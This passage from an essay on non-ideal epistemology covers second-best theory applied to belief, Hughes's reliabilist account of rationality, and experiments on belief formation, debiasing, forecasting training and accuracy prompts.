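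### The second best

Economists have studied this kind of problem since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their general theory of the second best. A standard example is a monopoly that makes a polluting product. A perfect market would have neither monopoly nor pollution. But if a government breaks up the monopoly and does nothing else, prices fall, people buy more of the product and the pollution gets worse. Lawson (2022) writes in *The Epistemology of Second Best* that, in general, it is unclear whether moving only part of the way towards an ideal makes things better or worse, even by the standards that made it the ideal.

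In *Second best epistemology*, DiPaolo (2019) applies the idea to people who make mistakes. He distinguishes norms of perfection, which describe how a perfect believer behaves, from norms of compensation, which guide imperfect people in making up for their imperfections. One norm of compensation is that people should take their own fallibility into account. A perfect believer might do well to stand firm when others disagree with her, and even to be somewhat dogmatic, but these may be bad habits for imperfect people. The mother copies such a habit when she reasons that her daughter would never steal, so there must be something wrong with the footage. Someone who never made mistakes about her family could safely reason like that, but the mother isn't that accurate.

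Schwarz likes the distinction because it lets us say that in one sense people should believe whatever their evidence supports, and in another sense they should not. But he wants an argument that people ought to compensate for the risk of error at all, since some philosophers think they should accept it. The mother's case may provide part of that argument. She can predict which way she is likely to go wrong, and it is hard to see why someone who cares about the truth would accept a risk she can foresee and easily reduce.

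Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, asks whether the economists' mathematics really applies to beliefs. This is hard to answer partly because "approximating an ideal" has several meanings. It might mean having as many features of the ideal as possible, and we don't need a theorem to see that this can go wrong. An ideal party has a hundred guests and cake for a hundred, but if nobody comes, the cake is pointless. Daoust thinks DiPaolo's examples are of this kind. Keeping the ideal *relationships* between features seems much safer, since one slice per guest is a good rule however many people come.

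Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem, which is about relationships between quantities, shows that this rule can fail too. In their model, someone chooses at least three quantities, within some limit, to maximize something such as welfare. At the best combination, the gain from slightly increasing any one quantity exactly equals the loss from reducing any other to stay within the limit. Suppose a new obstacle prevents this balance for one pair of quantities. The best combination still available will then generally upset the balance for the other pairs as well.

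In an example from Daoust, Anna knows that two claims, A and B, are independent and that the chance that both are true is 0.5, so the product of her credences in A and B should be 0.5. Her credences in B and not-B should also add up to 1. Daoust measures how far she is from the ideal by squaring the amount by which she misses each target and adding the squares.

1. A limit on which credences she can combine still leaves her able to hit both targets, with credences of about 0.772 in A, 0.648 in B and 0.352 in not-B. Her score is 0.
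2. A further obstacle rules this out. Her best credences are now about 0.892, 0.701 and 0.235, which miss both targets, and her score is about 0.0198.
3. If she insisted that her credences in B and not-B add up to exactly 1, the best she could do would be about 0.0245.

So she does better by breaking both norms slightly than by keeping one of them perfectly. But the obstacle in step 2 is only an equation, and Daoust doesn't describe a psychological quirk that would produce it. He also admits that the model doesn't easily fit the limits people usually have in mind, such as being able to make only a limited number of inferences. The example shows that the problem can arise for credences, but not that it often does.

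His other application, to scientific communities, is more realistic. Scientists reach important truths more often if they use a variety of methods, rely on each other's results and criticise each other's work. A funding agency can't pay for all the new methods, conferences and repeat experiments it would like, and what it spends on one affects the value of the others. Criticism works better among people with different methods, but they find it harder to take each other's word. If the agency can't support enough variety, the ideal balance between trust and criticism may no longer be the best one. Philip Kitcher had already argued that a community can gain from its members' faults. When the evidence favours one theory over its rival by only 0.51 to 0.49, it is better if some scientists fail to see this and keep working on the rival.

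### When partial improvement is safe

Daoust's work also suggests that people can safely approach an ideal when each factor contributes separately, because improving one then can't reduce what another contributes. Approaching the ideal can make things worse when the best value for one factor depends on the values of the others. For example, petrol is useless without a car, and drinking and driving may each be pleasant but are dangerous together.

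The doctor multiplies her starting odds by the weight she gives the test, so correcting an error in one can make her conclusion less accurate if the other is still wrong. Her credence that the patient is infected and her credence that Mexico's currency is the peso have no bearing on each other and add separately to her total inaccuracy, so she can correct either one on its own. People can therefore usually fix a mistake about one subject without making their beliefs about an unrelated subject worse, but when several errors affect the same conclusion, they should look for the others before fixing one. Carr's defence of ideal requirements in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* allows for such cases.

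McKenna is more pessimistic. According to Tomat, in *Linking the Normative and the Descriptive*, he holds that people who try to approximate the ideals of mainstream epistemology will often make their situation worse. His example is the detached scientist, who has no personal interest in the topic and keeps values out of her research. McKenna thinks this makes science worse, and that scientists should be guided by the right values instead. If he is right, though, detachment may never have been the ideal, and scientists would be wrong to want it even if they could achieve it. Their problem would then differ from that of the doctor, who is aiming at the right thing.

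### Rational without being ideal

So far, limited people have been trying to get closer to what a perfect thinker would believe. In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, Hughes suggests that they may already be fully rational where they are. He names two existing approaches to limited thinkers:

- Non-ideal Bayesians start from the norms of probability and relax them, or ask people to approximate them. Staffel belongs here.
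- Defenders of ecological rationality, such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, think that quick rules of thumb can be rational in the right environment, even if the resulting beliefs systematically violate the norms of probability.

His own account doesn't obviously belong with either, though he thinks it may fit well with ecological rationality. It comes from reliabilism, the view that we should judge a belief by whether the person formed it in a way that tends to get things right. Roughly, you should believe the answer to a question if you can reliably get it right, and if you can't, you should suspend judgement for that reason.

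This explains his verdicts about the unproved theorem and the rain in Paris. He could only guess whether the theorem is true, so he ought to have no opinion, whereas an ideal thinker he calls SuperMind ought to believe it. He denies that this makes him less rational than she is. If he tried to be more like her, he would do worse. If he gave the chance of rain to five decimal places, as she does, he would resemble her more closely, but he would be guessing. He can reliably get his vaguer estimate right.

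The account depends on what "can" means, since Hughes could perhaps prove the theorem after years of study and with drugs that don't yet exist. He answers that only situations much like his actual one count. Even so, a taxi driver on a busy roundabout could pull over and work out 9 × 12, and Hughes thinks the driver may suspend judgement while he concentrates on the road. But someone with overwhelming evidence that his friend is a murderer isn't allowed to suspend judgement just because he doesn't want to believe it. Hughes admits that he doesn't know what distinguishes these cases. He proposes to decide which circumstances count by first judging whether the person is rational, so his account can't settle disputed cases.

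### Whether limits excuse a belief

Hughes uses the account to argue against the idea that the standards for limited thinkers are partly conventions, an idea that Carr and Dogramaci make attractive. He argues that we don't need a convention to explain why people are not permitted to infer Fermat's Last Theorem from the axioms in one step, since almost anyone who tried it would be guessing. If someone could reliably see that the theorem follows, she would be rational to believe it, whatever her neighbours thought. He compares her to a person whose eyesight is good enough to see a rabbit two miles away.

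Hughes also denies that we need a convention to explain why we excuse slow reasoning but not bias. He says rationality depends on what a limitation leads people to do. A slow reasoner is rational if he suspends judgement but not if he guesses. Someone whose bias leads him to a belief is irrational, but he would be rational if he suspended judgement because he knew he was biased. This seems right, and it makes the distinction look much less arbitrary.

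On this account, people therefore needn't form beliefs that they can't form reliably, but they may be required to avoid beliefs that they can't help having. Hughes imagines Morris, who can believe that it is cold and wet but can't reliably infer that it is wet. Hughes thinks that Morris is rational to have no opinion about whether it is wet, and that we resist this only because the inference is so easy for us. But biased beliefs are irrational on this account even if the bias is hardwired into the person's brain.

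These approaches would give the doctor different advice. A non-ideal Bayesian would tell her to bring her starting odds and faith in the test closer to the right values, preferably together. Gigerenzer might tell her to use a short checklist that has worked well on similar patients, and not to worry about whether the answers fit together as probabilities. Tomat, who also draws on Thorstad's work on limited inquirers, adds that her answers need only be good enough. Hughes would tell her to have an opinion only if her way of judging reliably gets such cases right, and otherwise to admit that she doesn't know. He hasn't yet extended his account from belief and suspending judgement to credences, so he has no advice about the odds themselves.

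The advice from Gigerenzer and Hughes is easier to follow because the doctor doesn't need to know the ideal answer, though she does need to know how often her judgements turn out right. If she never learns what happened to her patients, the checklist and her own hunches may seem equally good to her.

On Hughes's account, the mother's belief in her daughter's innocence is irrational, although she can't help it, because she can't reliably judge whether the girl is a thief. She would be rational if she could admit that she is no judge of this and really suspend judgement for that reason. If she can't do that either, Hughes allows that she may be in a dilemma in which no attitude she could take would be rational.

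## What experiments show about instructions to believe better

A non-ideal Bayesian, Gigerenzer and Hughes would each give the doctor different advice, but the advice is useful only if it changes what she thinks. Psychologists have tested several kinds of instruction about how to believe or judge well. They have also tested whether people can consider a claim without believing it, which matters for any norm about forming beliefs.

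### Whether understanding a claim means believing it

Descartes thought that people first understand a claim and then accept or reject it. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim already involves accepting it, and that people can reject it only afterwards, with some effort. Mandelbaum's view that people believe whatever they entertain is a modern version of Spinoza's. Helton used it to show how a norm might turn out to be a pseudo-norm, and Wei used it against the idea that people infer beliefs from norms.

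The main evidence comes from Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) showed people sentences such as "A monishna is a star", which supposedly translated Hopi words. The word "true" or "false" followed two thirds of the sentences, and on some trials participants had to do another small task when it appeared. This interruption should have made both labels harder to remember if Descartes was right, but only "false" if Spinoza was right, because anyone who missed that label would go on believing the sentence.

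The results favoured Spinoza's view. *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, on Read the Sequences, reports that people correctly identified 58 per cent of the true sentences when interrupted and 55 per cent when not. For false sentences, interruption cut the figure from 55 to 35 per cent.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, tried the idea on more serious judgements. Participants played the part of trial judges and read two crime reports aloud from a screen. They knew that black text was true and red text was false. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other look milder. Half the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. All of them then recommended prison terms of between 0 and 20 years, with these averages:

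| | False statements made the crime look worse | False statements made it look milder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted participants | 11.15 years | 5.83 years | 5.32 years |
| Undistracted participants | 7.03 years | 6.03 years | 1.00 year |

In another experiment, people faced time pressure instead of distraction, and false information about a student then affected how much they liked the student.

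The courtroom experiment was small, with 35 participants in its crucial comparison according to *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018). Pantazi and her colleagues got different results when they tried to repeat it. In one attempt, 74 students listened to the reports in French. One speaker gave only true statements, and the other gave only false ones, which the students knew came from unrelated cases. Half the students also had to count forms of the verb *avoir*. The false statements influenced judgements by roughly half a standard deviation, whether or not the students were counting verbs. In a closer copy of the original, 43 students read the reports on a screen, and the false statements again influenced both groups.

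Undistracted people therefore seem less well protected than Gilbert's figures suggest. Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020) found in *Is justice blind or myopic?* that statements people have been told are false also sway professional judges. This is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's explanation, which predicts that people with attention to spare will reject what they know is false. The false statements had more influence on students who misremembered more of them as true. Perhaps the students never believed the statements while reading them, but later forgot which ones were false.

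Another possibility is that distracted people guess. In *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, Street and Kingstone (2016) showed 82 students silent clips of people talking, each followed by the word "Truth" or "Lie". A tone interrupted some of the labels. Later the students had to recall which label went with each speaker. Those who could answer only "truth" or "lie" leaned towards "truth" when a tone had interrupted the label. Those who could also answer "unsure" didn't, although they used that answer only about a tenth of the time. Street and Kingstone conclude that interruption leaves people undecided, and that they guess "truth" because most people are honest most of the time.

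In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) had 208 participants read claims about invented brands. Badges marked most of the claims as true or false, and the rest had no badge. If the mind treats every claim as true unless it has marked it as false, it should store a claim with a "true" badge in the same way as a claim with no badge, and people should remember "true" badges worse than "false" ones. Using a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, Nadarevic and Bell found that participants remembered both equally well, whether most of the claims were true or most were false. This favours Descartes's view that we can understand a claim without believing it, though remembering a badge isn't the same as believing the claim.

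The most direct challenge comes from *Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022), which repeated the Hopi experiment but varied how plausible the sentences were. Interrupted participants didn't treat implausible sentences as true, and seemed to treat them as false from the start. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) also reports an argument that the tendency to believe depends on the situation, since distrustful people may be quick to reject even accurate information.

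People probably don't believe everything they understand, so "Form beliefs only on good evidence" needn't be a pseudo-norm, at least for what people read and hear. But these results don't show that anyone follows the norm. People may reject an implausible sentence as automatically as they accept a plausible one, without considering evidence. The experiments also don't cover perception. The woman in Wei's example, who sees a car speeding towards her, may still believe it is coming before she can evaluate anything.

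### Being fair and considering the opposite

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Each side was more impressed by the study it agreed with, and afterwards each reported holding its original view more strongly. These were people's own reports of how their views had changed, and researchers who measure attitudes before and after have often found less of a shift.

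Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, then compared two ways of preventing this bias. They asked some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror weighing all the evidence fairly. Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017) describes this as a motivational instruction, because it tells people what to aim for. The other instruction told participants to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

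Asking people to be fair made little difference. Considering the opposite worked much better, and people who did it were no longer so much harder on research they disliked. In a second experiment, participants had to assess someone's personality. People tend to ask questions that suit what they already suspect, such as asking a supposed extravert about parties. Considering the opposite corrected this better than an appeal to fairness did. The two experiments by Lord and colleagues had 150 participants in total.

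Perhaps the request to be fair failed because the participants thought they already were. Someone who finds a study unconvincing usually thinks the study is weak, not that she is biased. Asking her to be unbiased doesn't tell her where to look for the mistake, but asking what she would have made of the opposite result does. The mother would probably insist that she was being fair to the shop owner. But if she asked herself whether she would have doubted the camera had it shown her daughter paying, she would have to admit that she wouldn't.

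The experiments support Rettler's assumption that people can sometimes improve their beliefs by reflecting on purpose, though they measured judgements made in a single session, not beliefs that people had held for years. The norm of fairness may still influence people, since the participants who received no special instruction presumably accepted it too and might have judged worse without it. The experiments also don't prove that considering the opposite guides belief in the philosophers' sense. The instruction may work by bringing a neglected possibility to mind, and the evidence could then change people's judgements without their following any norm.

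Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, found a similar benefit when they asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning a price that was too high or too low. The price swayed the experts less if they had first thought of reasons why it might be wrong. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that people who had to list ten ways in which a past event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely. Thinking of ten was hard, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many. Similarly, if the mother struggled to think of ten reasons why her daughter might have stolen, she might end up surer than before of her daughter's innocence.

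### An hour of training in probability

Most of these experiments measured bias, but a less biased person can still be wrong. Forecasting tournaments measure accuracy directly. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored tournaments in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compares volunteers the organisers trained with volunteers they did not.

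The training took less than an hour. Among other things, it taught forecasters to start from how often similar events have happened and to revise their estimates as news came in. The organisers scored forecasts with the Brier score, the same sum of squared gaps that measured the inaccuracy of the neighbour's credences, so lower scores are better. In each of the four years, trained forecasters' scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than untrained forecasters'.

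The score rewards people for stating their real credences. Suppose a forecaster's credence in an event is 0.7. If she says 0.7, she will score 0.18 if it happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, so she can expect 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If she exaggerates and says 0.9, she can expect a worse score, 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50. Because forecasters do best by reporting what they think, it is more likely that the training changed their credences and not just the numbers they typed.

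An improvement of this size is modest for any one forecast. A forecaster who gave 0.7 to an event that happened would have improved her score by 10 per cent by saying about 0.72 instead. But the training took only an hour, and the gain recurred each year on new questions. The gain was also in accuracy, which most research on bias doesn't measure.

The result fits Spohn's and Staffel's views better than the view that a norm is useful only if people can meet it fully. None of the forecasters became a perfect Bayesian, but trying to reason more like one brought them closer to the truth. But the tutorial combined several pieces of advice, so the overall result can't show which of them helped. Some may have worked by getting people to look up more information, which is inquiry and doesn't require direct control over belief. The same organisers also ran all four tournaments, and their volunteers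 liked forecasting enough to spend months on it, whereas the mother may be less willing to learn.

### Reminders that accuracy matters

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, suggest that people often share false news because they aren't thinking about whether it is true. They asked some participants whether headlines were accurate and others whether they would share them. The first group rated 18 per cent of the false headlines that suited their politics as accurate, but the second group was willing to share 37 per cent of them. Researchers usually try to remedy this with a prompt that takes a few seconds. They ask people to judge whether a single unrelated headline is accurate before deciding what to share.

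In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 of their own group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. Accuracy prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by about 10 per cent compared with no prompt. For example, if 30 in every 100 people would have shared a false story without a prompt, about 27 would still share it after seeing one.

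Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, found weaker evidence for the effect when they repeated an earlier experiment by Pennycook's group on headlines about Covid-19. With 701 participants, they found no effect. After adding another 882, they found that the prompt made people favour true headlines over false ones more when sharing, but only by about a seventh of a standard deviation. The effect is probably real but small, and it may not last long after the prompt.

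None of this shows that prompts change what people believe. Someone may decide not to share a story she already doubted, without changing her opinion of it. The gap between 18 and 37 per cent suggests that many people already had the right belief and weren't using it.

The difference between sharing and believing also explains why a reminder about truth could work here, despite Glüer and Wikforss's argument. "Share only what is true" has the same structure as the trader's rule about copper. A person can first judge whether a headline is true and then, because of the rule, decide not to share it. "Believe only what is true" can't guide her in this way, because once she has judged whether the headline is true, she has no further step to take. So accuracy prompts may be a good example of guidance by a norm of truth, but that norm applies to sharing.

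### How much control people think they have

Alston relied on his readers to confirm, from their own experience, that people can't believe at will. Psychologists and philosophers have since asked larger numbers of people about control over belief. *Choosing and Refusing* (Turri, Rose and Buckwalter, 2018) reports seven experiments in which people judged what characters in short stories believed. Participants were quite willing to say that someone had believed something voluntarily. The paper concludes that the idea of voluntary belief makes sense. It also takes the results as some evidence that people really can believe voluntarily, assuming that ordinary people are competent judges of one another's minds.

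That assumption is doubtful, because participants may say a character chose to believe something when she only decided to act as if it were true, which Alston called accepting it. They may also be thinking of someone who chooses to stop doubting, or to listen to one side. The experiments are evidence against the claim that "She decided to believe it" is nonsense, like "She decided to be taller than herself", but they can't show that anyone has ever decided to believe something.

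*People Judge Others to Have More Voluntary Control Over Beliefs Than They Themselves Do* (Cusimano and Goodwin, 2020) reports seven studies in which people thought others could change their beliefs at will more easily than they could themselves. This was true whether the others were strangers or people close to them, and whether or not they agreed with them. Cusimano and Goodwin's explanation is that when people consider one of their own beliefs, they think of the evidence for it and feel compelled by it, but they don't imagine other people feeling the same pressure.

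These judgements can't all be accurate if people generally have about the same amount of control over their beliefs. They must be overestimating other people's control or underestimating their own. Their judgements about themselves may be wrong because the feeling that the evidence compels them can be misleading. The mother would say that she believes her daughter because she knows her, and wouldn't mention how much she wants it to be true. The mother's sister may be wrong that the mother could change her mind by deciding to, but right about why she doesn't.

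Later work suggests that people think others have only limited control over their beliefs. In six experiments reported in *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning*, Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues (2024) found that people expect others to be able to reason their way to rational beliefs, but not to override their reasoning and adopt irrational ones. This is close to the view that control over belief consists in responding to reasons. It would also explain why the neighbours might be impatient with the mother. They think that she only has to look at the footage and reason about it, and that anyone can do that. Asking more neighbours would show what they expect of her, but not whether she can do it.
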